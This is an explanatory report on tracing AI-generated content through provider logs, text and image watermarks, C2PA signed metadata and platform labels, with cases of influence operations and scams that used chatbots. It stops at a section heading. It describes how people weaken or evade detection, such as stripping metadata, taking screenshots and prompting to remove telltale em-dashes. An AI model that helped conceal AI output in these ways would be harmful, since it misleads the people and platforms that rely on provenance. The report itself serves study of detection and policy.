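# Tracing where AI model outputs end up, and what the traces show about real-world impact

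## What a traced output can and cannot show

Tracing AI outputs means finding text, images, recordings or code that an AI model produced, outside the product they were made in, and working out where they went. AI companies do this to catch people who misuse their models. Academic researchers do it to estimate how much of the web or the scientific literature AI now writes. Governments are interested because traced outputs are one of the few kinds of direct evidence about what AI does outside the laboratory. A count of AI outputs is usually not a measure of damage, though it is easy to mistake it for one.

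OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of the company's periodic reports on accounts it has banned, describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for the wording and found six of the seven on X, each on a different account. According to X's statistics, the most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-seen had 57. The investigators could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to accounts with no declared connection to Rybar, and they saw no mainstream news outlet amplifying the operation's content. The trace also does not show whether the tweets changed anyone's mind or led anyone to act.

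### Five stages

A full trail has five stages. A model generates an output, someone publishes it, people see it, some of them act on it, and harm or benefit follows. For the Rybar tweets, the evidence covers only the first three stages. A model generated seven tweets, at least six were published, and their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

Prevalence is the share of a defined collection, such as web pages, papers, emails or code commits, that AI made or substantially rewrote. Reach is how many real people saw or received an item. A view count is only a rough estimate of reach, since one person can view a post twice and automated accounts can inflate the total. Effect is how actions and their consequences changed because the item was AI-made, compared with what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the word "uplift" for a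 similar comparison, between the harm an actor caused with AI and the harm the same actor would have caused without it.

OpenAI concluded that follower count more likely explains the difference in the tweets' views than AI authorship does, since the account with the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers and the account with the least-viewed had 827. AI authorship cannot explain why one tweet did better than another, since all six came from the same prompt, so the inference is sound. But the comparison includes no human-written tweets, so it cannot show whether the same accounts would have posted less, or posted something duller, if a person had needed to write each one. Similarly, DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, says AI can raise the quantity and quality of influence campaigns generally but leaves open whether the campaigns move public opinion.

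Sometimes the effects of a suspected AI output are documented but its origin is not. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and that 32 passenger and freight services ran late. The bridge was intact. Two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary from the law firm CMS, still described the origin of the image as unverified and AI generation as a suspicion.

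Even if someone proved that AI made the picture, AI's effect would still be unclear. In a written answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025), the rail minister Lord Hendy explained that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. If a hoax phone call would have stopped the trains just as well, AI's contribution to the delays (the marginal risk, in the language of risk assessment) may have been small, but it may have been large if nobody would have bothered to make the call. Estimating that contribution would require knowing how many such hoaxes happen with and without image generators, which a single case cannot show.

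Some outputs also don't pass through all five stages in public. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) discusses patients who use a chatbot to diagnose themselves. The patient reads the answer and acts on it, and nobody else sees it. Much of AI's benefit and some of its harm probably happen this way, and a search of published material will find none of it.

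### Tracing outward and tracing inward

The Rybar trace began inside the company that ran the model. AI companies keep provider logs, which are records of accounts, prompts and outputs, so an investigator can start from a suspicious account and look outside the company for the text it generated. The logs also contain a great deal that never appears in public and that a search of social media would miss. The main Rybar user, for instance, also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, and the most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

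Logs also help when an operator has tried to hide the use of AI. One user in OpenAI's cases, who wrote articles praising Russia's role in Africa, sometimes told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes so that the text would look less like AI writing. Investigators still matched one of the articles to a Ghanaian news site, although the dashes in the original had disappeared and left the sentences garbled. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Russian operatives set up a fake research organization in Latin America with ChatGPT's help. Much of what the organization published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Anyone screening those publications for AI text could have cleared most of them and missed the operation.

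Logs rarely contain the outcome. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that ran a romance scam against Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. Published cases are also selected. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate.

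The larger gap is that a company's logs cover only its own customers, and some models can be used without going through any such company. Open-weight models, for example, have trained parameters that anyone can download. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes open-weight models run on rented servers, where a host still receives and processes usage data, from those run on people's own hardware, where the hosts are so small and scattered that collecting data at scale becomes very difficult. In the second case, there are no provider logs from which to start a trace.

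OpenAI once learned by luck what happened after its model refused a request. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, and the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Other reports from this user described teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If the user had polished the reports elsewhere, OpenAI's logs would have contained only the refused request.

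Tracing inward means starting from material in the world and checking whether AI made it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran AI detection on pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used a language model to read French-language propaganda articles and flag any passage that looked like a leak from the generating process, such as a stray piece of the instructions. This kind of work needs no access to a provider's logs and can pick up text from a model run on a private computer, because the evidence is in the text itself.

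Searching public material for AI text seldom reveals who wrote the prompt or why, or how many other outputs that person threw away. It also misclassifies some AI text as human and some human writing as AI. It cannot reach private material. The Indonesian romance scam began with public advertisements, but the scammers used private Telegram chats to pressure victims to pay, and no web archive contains those chats.

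### The methods, and three questions for any count

Seven kinds of evidence do most of the work, and investigators often combine them:

- A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that goes into an output at the moment of generation and that the matching detector can read.
- Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin that travels with a file, and its main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials.
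- Platform records, such as labels and view counts, help to show where an item appeared and roughly how many people saw it.
- Leftover traces are signs of AI use that remain in published material by accident or custom, for example a chatbot phrase, a leaked instruction or a co-author line.
- A classifier, or detector, is a model that judges from the content alone whether an item is AI-made.
- Word statistics use shifts in vocabulary to produce a corpus-level estimate, meaning an estimate of the AI share of a whole collection that does not judge any single item.
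- Provider logs connect an output to the account and the prompt behind it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, presents watermarks, metadata and detectors as aids to studying the real-world impact of AI content. It acknowledges that people can remove watermarks and metadata, and that detectors have limited success. The word "impact" slightly overstates what these tools can show. They can establish that AI made a published item, and platform records can add some information about its reach, but none of them shows what a reader did next.

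To interpret a count from any of these methods, a reader needs to know what it is a share of, how it was measured, and what to compare it with. For example, the ChatGPT user in the Chinese operation recorded in one status report that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts drew more than 300 shares or comments. That is under 0.3%, but the figure alone doesn't show that AI propaganda is weak.

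The share covers all the unit's posts and does not separate the ones AI wrote from the ones its human staff wrote. The unit measured it and gave it in an internal report, and OpenAI notes that checking some of the user's claims would take evidence that only the platforms hold. There is no figure for the same unit before it had AI, or for ordinary accounts of the same size. The number is still useful because it suggests that very few of the posts attracted much engagement, but it is not evidence of what AI added.

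The comparison is usually the hardest part. Lai and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of investigators and researchers, recommend settling four questions before measuring change: how to detect AI content reliably, what baseline to use, whether the system under study is controlled or sprawling, and what else influences it. A hospital is fairly controlled, and can record each use of AI in note-taking or diagnosis and then check how patients fared. A disaster evacuation is much messier. Researchers can count the people who stayed, but some never received the order and others could not afford to leave, so it may be impossible to isolate the influence of one fake post. Fraud falls in between, because people tracked losses from online scams before generative AI existed, which gives researchers at least a baseline.

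Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off experiments or surveys that tested, for instance, whether people could tell AI content from human content.

### Why tests before release cannot supply this evidence

The tests AI developers run before releasing a model cannot replace tracing, because they cover only what the model can generate, which is the first of the five stages. No test of ChatGPT could have predicted that one of the Rybar tweets would get 57 views and another from the same batch over 150,000, since the follower counts of X accounts are not a property of the model.

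Stein and colleagues argue more generally that risks arise from use and depend on how a system interacts with people, institutions and other software. Connecting a model to new tools, for example, can extend its capabilities in ways that its testers did not foresee. They draw a comparison with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration keeps monitoring drugs after approval and can add warnings or withdraw a product. They want governments to link three kinds of information about AI after its release: which businesses build on which models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and social effects follow. Searching online content for AI outputs is a way to gather the second kind. On this view, a trace is much more useful when it can be linked to a record of harm, and the Lancaster bridge case shows how easily that link can fail even when the harm is well documented.

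*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the Partnership on AI, makes similar recommendations. It calls for companies to share usage information, support research on social impact, report incidents and pass on user feedback. It treats open models as a separate challenge and recommends research into methods for collecting the information.

### The search for GPT-2 in the wild

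In 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to base a release partly on evidence of this sort, with its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) recounts that the company worried about misuse and published the model in stages, starting with the smallest version. It spaced out the stages to allow time for studying risks and benefits. In August 2019, when a version with 774 million parameters was already public, OpenAI planned to release the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, a few months later, but said that malicious use of the smaller version could change the plan.

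Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, found that people gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Both results concern what people could do with the model. To learn what they were actually doing with it, OpenAI monitored public forums. In November 2019 it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so and no instances of it.

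Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent of the exercise but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as a way to set a precedent, since the field had no past examples of handling high-stakes research and would need some.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights, so it had no logs from copies that people ran on their own machines and could only work backward from text found elsewhere. Its classifier detected about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low for use without other evidence. The company also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A forum search is a reasonable way to find people who boast about a new tool or swap instructions for it, but it would miss a phishing email that someone wrote with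 GPT-2 and sent to a single inbox.

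## Watermarks hidden in text, images and sound

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 without a watermark, so anyone looking for its text later had to rely on a classifier. The EU's AI Act has required AI companies to make their output machine-identifiable since 2 August 2026, and three of the best-known chatbots now mark at least some of their text. Google says more than 180 billion images and videos carry its watermark. But the companies control the detectors, and so far outside researchers can learn very little from the detectors about how much AI content is in circulation.

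### How a key marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe a scheme that interferes slightly with the draw:

1. A secret key and the tokens just written determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The split changes from one token to the next.
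2. The software raises the model's raw scores for the favoured tokens by a small fixed amount, and the draw goes ahead. Favoured tokens come up more often than they otherwise would, though an obviously right word can still win from the other side.
3. Later, someone with the same key takes a passage, rebuilds the split at each token and counts how many favoured tokens it contains. This requires neither the model nor the prompt.

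Suppose the favoured part is a fraction γ of the vocabulary. A person writing without the key will land on favoured tokens at a rate of about γ, so a passage of T tokens should contain around γT of them. If the detector finds g, it computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the excess over the expected count, measured in standard deviations. Take 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so 130 favoured tokens give z ≈ 4.2. An unmarked passage would score that high about once in 90,000 tries.

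That is strong evidence about a single essay, but in a search of 10 million unmarked web pages of the same length, the same threshold would raise about 110 false alarms. Those errors matter little if the collection also contains 100,000 marked pages, but if it contains only 100, at least half of the flags are wrong. A stricter threshold of z = 6, or 143 favoured tokens out of 200, cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in a billion per page, so even one in the whole search is unlikely, but it also misses every marked page that scored 130. The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which is often untrue of web text because a page that repeats a phrase also repeats the splits. A real search could therefore raise more than 110 false alarms at the original threshold unless the detector counts each repeated phrase once.

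### SynthID-Text and its successors

Raising the scores of favoured tokens changes what the model is likely to write. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, can leave those probabilities unchanged and alter only the source of randomness used to pick tokens. The model draws several candidate tokens in the normal way. SynthID-Text then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a random-looking number, and picks one by a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector recomputes the numbers for a passage and takes their average, which tends to be higher in watermarked text.

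A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why this works. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, and the key assigns each word a random number, either 0 or 1. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the winner's number averages 0.5. The rest of the time the word with the higher number wins, and its number averages 0.75. Over many such choices, marked text therefore averages 0.625, against 0.5 for unmarked text. The key favours "cold" as often as "warm", so across many contexts each word still appears half the time. The real system runs more rounds, which strengthens the signal.

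Dathathri, See and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in October 2024, together with a live test on Gemini, Google's chatbot. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the test covered close to 20 million responses, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. This showed that a company could mark text at scale without putting off its users. But the test measured only what people thought of the answers, not whether anyone could recognise them after a user had pasted them into a web page. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the test itself, reported only aggregate results, and used a configuration designed to keep quality equal.

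In their own experiment, they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of unmarked passages would be falsely flagged. The detector found 39% of the marked passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, came out in October 2026. It also tilts the odds between words, but it explicitly limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the key may use up. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones at the same 1% target. These figures look much better than the SynthID-Text ones, but the models, subjects and detectors all differ, and OpenAI gave no numbers for its own comparison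 of the two methods. Google and Anthropic may also be running stronger versions than the public code. As of September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it calibrated the detector for a deployed text watermark, or the detector's error rates at scale.

### Which chatbots mark their text

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support text watermarks, going back to Opus 3, but six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings.

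According to Search Engine Journal, Google says that it marks text from the Gemini app and website. OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU. In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Product | Text marked? | Who can check text for the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and website | Yes, since 2024 | Google's public detector does not accept text |
| Claude, including its API and cloud partners | Yes, worldwide, on supported models | Approved organisations, including independent researchers |
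| ChatGPT and Codex | For eligible users in the EU, under a rollout announced in October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI's API | On some models, if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. The code accepts watermarking as one of several techniques, so signing it doesn't prove that a company's chatbot watermarks its text. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that the duty to make watermark detection work across companies starts on 2 February 2027.

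This patchwork would distort any count. A researcher who found more marked ChatGPT text on French websites than on American ones could not conclude that the French use ChatGPT more. A steep rise in marked text during late 2026 would mostly reflect companies switching their watermarks on.

### Short text, code and open-weight models

The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length if the share of favoured tokens stays fixed. A 200-token passage with 65% favoured tokens scores 4.2, but a 50-token post with the same share scores only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked posts would reach by chance. Tweets like the Rybar ones are therefore too short to identify one by one. Six such posts pooled into 300 tokens would score about 5.2, but an investigator can pool them only after learning that they belong together, which OpenAI learned from its logs.

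Code is hard to watermark because the next token is often nearly certain. In the one-round tournament, if two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the two candidates differ in fewer than one draw in ten, and the average number rises only from 0.5 to about 0.524. Reaching z ≈ 4.2 would then take about 8,000 tokens, compared with about 290 when two words are equally likely. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that code and factual passages generally carry less of the watermark. For example, only "Mathematica" correctly follows "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

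Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection on 364 programming tasks. Their detector ranked a watermarked program above an unwatermarked one 55% of the time for one model and 57% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

textGrain's watermark may be even harder to detect in predictable text. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compare textGrain with Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key fully determines each draw. They consider a text of n tokens in which the model's chance of departing from its top choice shrinks like n to the power −q. If all of the text keeps its mark, the basic version of textGrain is reliably detectable in long texts only when q is below 1/2, while Gumbel-max is detectable until q reaches 1. In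 a 10,000-token file, ignoring constants, the model departs from its top choice once in 100 tokens at textGrain's limit and once in the whole file at Gumbel-max's.

An open-weight model samples tokens on the user's own machine, so whoever runs it decides whether to turn on watermarking. Google has published the SynthID-Text code, and a widely used model library includes it, but using it is optional. Provider logs don't cover these locally generated outputs either. People can also weaken or remove watermarks that a company did apply, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made something.

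### Images, video and sound

Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark to an image after it is generated. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a trained encoder network that makes tiny changes to the finished picture and a matching decoder that reads them. The encoder does not depend on how the picture was made, so it works with any company's image generator. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao have all adopted SynthID. SynthID also marks the signal in audio and the frames in video, with a separate watermark in the video's soundtrack. A clip that combines real footage with a synthetic voice can therefore have a watermark only in the sound.

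The decoder produces a score for whether a mark is present. It can also recover a hidden message, 136 bits long in the version for partners, that distinguishes one deployment or customer from another. Such a message could in principle identify a user.

DeepMind tested the partner version against 30 kinds of alteration, including compression and cropping. Rijo reports that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of marked images across the worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next-best method. This was the developer's own test, and it doesn't establish the error rate of the detector that Google later opened to the public.

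A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would still raise false alarms in a scan of 10 million images. If 1% of the images carry a mark, it would correctly flag about 99,700 and wrongly flag about 9,900, so roughly one flag in eleven would be false. That is tolerable for counting marked images, especially since a researcher who knows the error rate can subtract the expected false alarms, but much less so for accusing the person who posted a particular picture.

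### From one file to a share of the web

Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion items. The figure passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) puts it above 180 billion that October. The last increase is roughly half a billion items a day. The watermark is added when a model generates an item, so the total includes pictures that users deleted a moment later. For this reason, and because it has no denominator, the total is not an estimate of prevalence.

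To estimate prevalence, a researcher needs to run the detector on a sample of published material. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and that support for Apple's marks is still to come. The site takes images, video and audio. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google limits daily use, bars bulk checking by software, and deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The site's documents give no accuracy rates.

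These terms suit a journalist checking one doubtful picture. If such a site had been open when the picture of the Lancaster bridge appeared, and the picture had come from a participating generator, Network Rail might have had a strong hint within minutes that it was AI-generated. A negative result would not have settled whether it was.

Public watermark verification tools do not suit surveys because researchers must upload each image by hand. If a researcher expects about 5% of the images on a platform to carry a mark, estimating the true figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes a random sample of about 1,800 images. Tracking ten platforms every month would take 18,000 uploads a month. The survey would measure only the share of images with a readable mark from a participating company, and the share made by AI could be far higher. Google's own usage figures would not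 provide a representative estimate either. People make about a million verification requests a day, but they tend to check pictures they already doubt, so the proportion that test positive would not represent the web. Google could run a survey with the technology it already has, or allow approved researchers to run one.

Text requires separate detectors, since each company's key reads only its own marks. If a researcher could run three of them on every page, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 3% of unmarked pages would get at least one false flag. A prevalence estimate can correct for this, because it does not depend on which pages are wrong. For a single detector, if f is the share of pages it flags, the true marked share p is

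p = (f − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 1% and flags 5% of 200-token pages. If it catches 80% of marked pages, as OpenAI found for psychology text, then p, the share of pages that are marked, is about 5.1%. If it catches 39%, as in the open test of SynthID-Text, p is about 10.5%, or twice as large. Ordinary web pages vary in subject, length and amount of editing, so a researcher studying them would not know which rate to use. Language adds to the uncertainty, because settings tuned for English do not carry over directly to Chinese, as Xiang Li, the textGrain report's first author, told Fan (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*.

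Li also warned that the mark cannot show how much of a passage AI wrote. Anthropic gives the example of translation. When Claude translates a human-written article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full mark. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. A count of marked pages would therefore include the translated article and probably miss the proofread one.

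### Marks that pass into other models

Some AI text ends up in the training data of another model, where no web search can find it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking makes language models radioactive* (2024) that a watermark can reveal this. A model trained on marked text picks up a slight bias towards the tokens that the key favours. Someone who holds the key can generate text from the suspect model and run the usual count on it, adding more text until the faint signal stands out. In one experiment with an open-weight model, marked text was detectable when it made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, a result that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

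Companies have a commercial interest in this because competitors can train cheaper models on their outputs, a practice called distillation. A stated purpose of TextSeal, the watermark that preceded *TextSeal2* (2026), is to protect against distillation. A positive test shows that marked text got into the training data, but not how. The developer may have collected the outputs deliberately or scraped web pages where other people had posted them. The effect could also complicate counts of published text. A model trained on Claude's answers might reproduce a weak version of Claude's mark, and a long enough document from that model could then test positive for Claude.

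## Signed metadata, platform labels and view counts

Unlike a watermark, signed metadata is separate from the pixels or wording of an output. A social media platform can read it when someone uploads a picture and then show viewers an "AI" label. In principle, this links the company that made an image to the platform that counts its views, but this often fails. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted realistic AI images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 posts.

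One of the files, a ChatGPT picture of a person walking down a street, carried both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok did not, even though it lists signed metadata among the signals it uses to detect AI content.

### What a C2PA record proves

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how software builds a record:

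1. The software writes a list of statements about the file. For an AI picture, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), these include the time of creation, the name of the generator and a code for the type of source. One code means that a trained model made the whole picture, and another means that someone used AI to alter existing material.
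2. The software computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them.
3. It bundles the statements and the hash together and signs the bundle with a private key.

Anyone with checking software can recompute the hash and test the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the holder of the key signed those statements, and nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. The statements may still be false. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood would also pass the check even if someone posted it as a picture of yesterday's flood.

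In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues reviewed the standard's security and concluded that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. In one example, a man showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another rejected it.

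Forgeries like this matter a great deal in court but probably less for counting AI images, since few people would go to the trouble of making them. Expired certificates could be a bigger problem for counting. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. A researcher who later counted only the valid records in an archive would therefore miss some that were valid when people posted the files.

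### Where the record gets lost

A file can lose its signed metadata before anyone uploads it, even if no one intends to deceive. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The site's download button kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Rijo notes that a screenshot also omits the metadata.

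Signed metadata can also be lost when a file is uploaded to a platform. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters confirmed that a Sora video carried a C2PA record, then posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to open.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month, with 516 posts on five platforms. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 and found that labelling depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform.

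| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on 5 platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
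| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 posts on 4 platforms | 36 posts (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X, 5 of 8 on YouTube |

Platforms have probably improved. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 posts in September, an increase too large to be chance. But Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten, so part of the difference may come from the files. Labelling varies a lot between tools. In the September test, the platforms labelled all seven posts made with Google's Gemini but only one of the seven made with Kling, a Chinese generator, although the Kling files also contained metadata identifying them as AI-made.

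The 61% figure slightly understates how often platforms label posts with machine-readable marks, because seven of the 59 posts came from Luma, a tool that added only a visible watermark. The platforms labelled two of those seven posts and 34 of the other 52 (65%).

None of these tests gives a false positive rate, because the testers posted only AI content. They would also need to post ordinary photographs, including some with light retouching. Wrong labels do occur, and people have few ways to contest them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found an appeal process for human-made work mislabelled as AI on only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo.

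Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own marks. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files, while the other platforms mostly didn't. People often save a video from one platform and post it on another, and without the metadata or a label, the second platform has no record to read.

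The C2PA standard provides a way for software to recover a record after a platform has stripped it from an image file. A watermark or a fingerprint of the image can point to a copy of the record in an online repository. This works only if someone has stored the copy and the next platform looks it up.

### Labels on ordinary posts

The testers did not remove or alter the marks in their files, but other people may. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 posts by searching the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with a few AI-related words. They examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for authentic. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label.

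That is about half the rate in the upload test. This may be because many of these files had lost their marks before upload or came from tools that never added any. But the two sets of files differ in other ways, and 43 is a small number. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers had coded as unclear or showing no signs of manipulation.

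A platform that labels few posts as AI may have little AI content or may be bad at finding it, so the share of labelled posts is not a reliable measure of prevalence. In the searches on risky subjects, 19% of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Assuming TikTok never labels human-made posts by mistake, its true AI share is about 18% if it labels 61% of its AI posts, and 33% if it labels 33% of them.

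Trends in labelling have the same problem. The share labelled as AI rose sharply for YouTube videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, shortly after YouTube introduced a new detection system in May. People may have uploaded more AI videos that summer, or YouTube may have become better at detecting them, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What the law now requires

Three sets of rules now require AI companies to mark their output, but they differ in what they ask of platforms.

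| Jurisdiction | Duties of AI companies and users | Duties of platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act, Article 50) | Companies put machine-readable marks in outputs. Professional users disclose deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest | No direct duty to label under Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from systems already on the market |
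| California (AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025) | Large AI companies embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Large platforms look for standard provenance data, show it to users and do not knowingly strip it | 2 August 2026 for AI companies, 1 January 2027 for platforms |
| China (labelling measures of 2025) | Companies add visible labels and labels in metadata. Users declare AI content when they post it | Platforms check the metadata and label posts as AI, possibly AI or suspected AI | 1 September 2025 |

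The EU's December date comes from a late amendment to the Act, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August. Companies that break the marking rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

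The EU's voluntary code of practice combines signed, time-stamped metadata with an invisible watermark, as the law firm PLMJ describes, so that one mark may survive if the other is lost. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 in July. Of the companies behind the ten generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, only Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. The others must still obey the law if they offer their tools in the EU, but they have not committed to combining these two marks.

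The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from the duty to disclose deepfakes, which could cover a large share of social media users. Whether viewers of their posts see a disclosure then depends on the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. It does not specify how platforms should detect deepfakes or what the labels should look like.

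California's rule against stripping metadata could help researchers more than the EU's rules do. If platforms comply, outsiders will be able to download a post and read its record themselves, even if the platform showed no label. China's three grades of label could let researchers count posts with confirmed metadata separately from those a platform only suspects are AI-generated, and see how much each group contributed to a rise in the total.

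### What platforms know and publish

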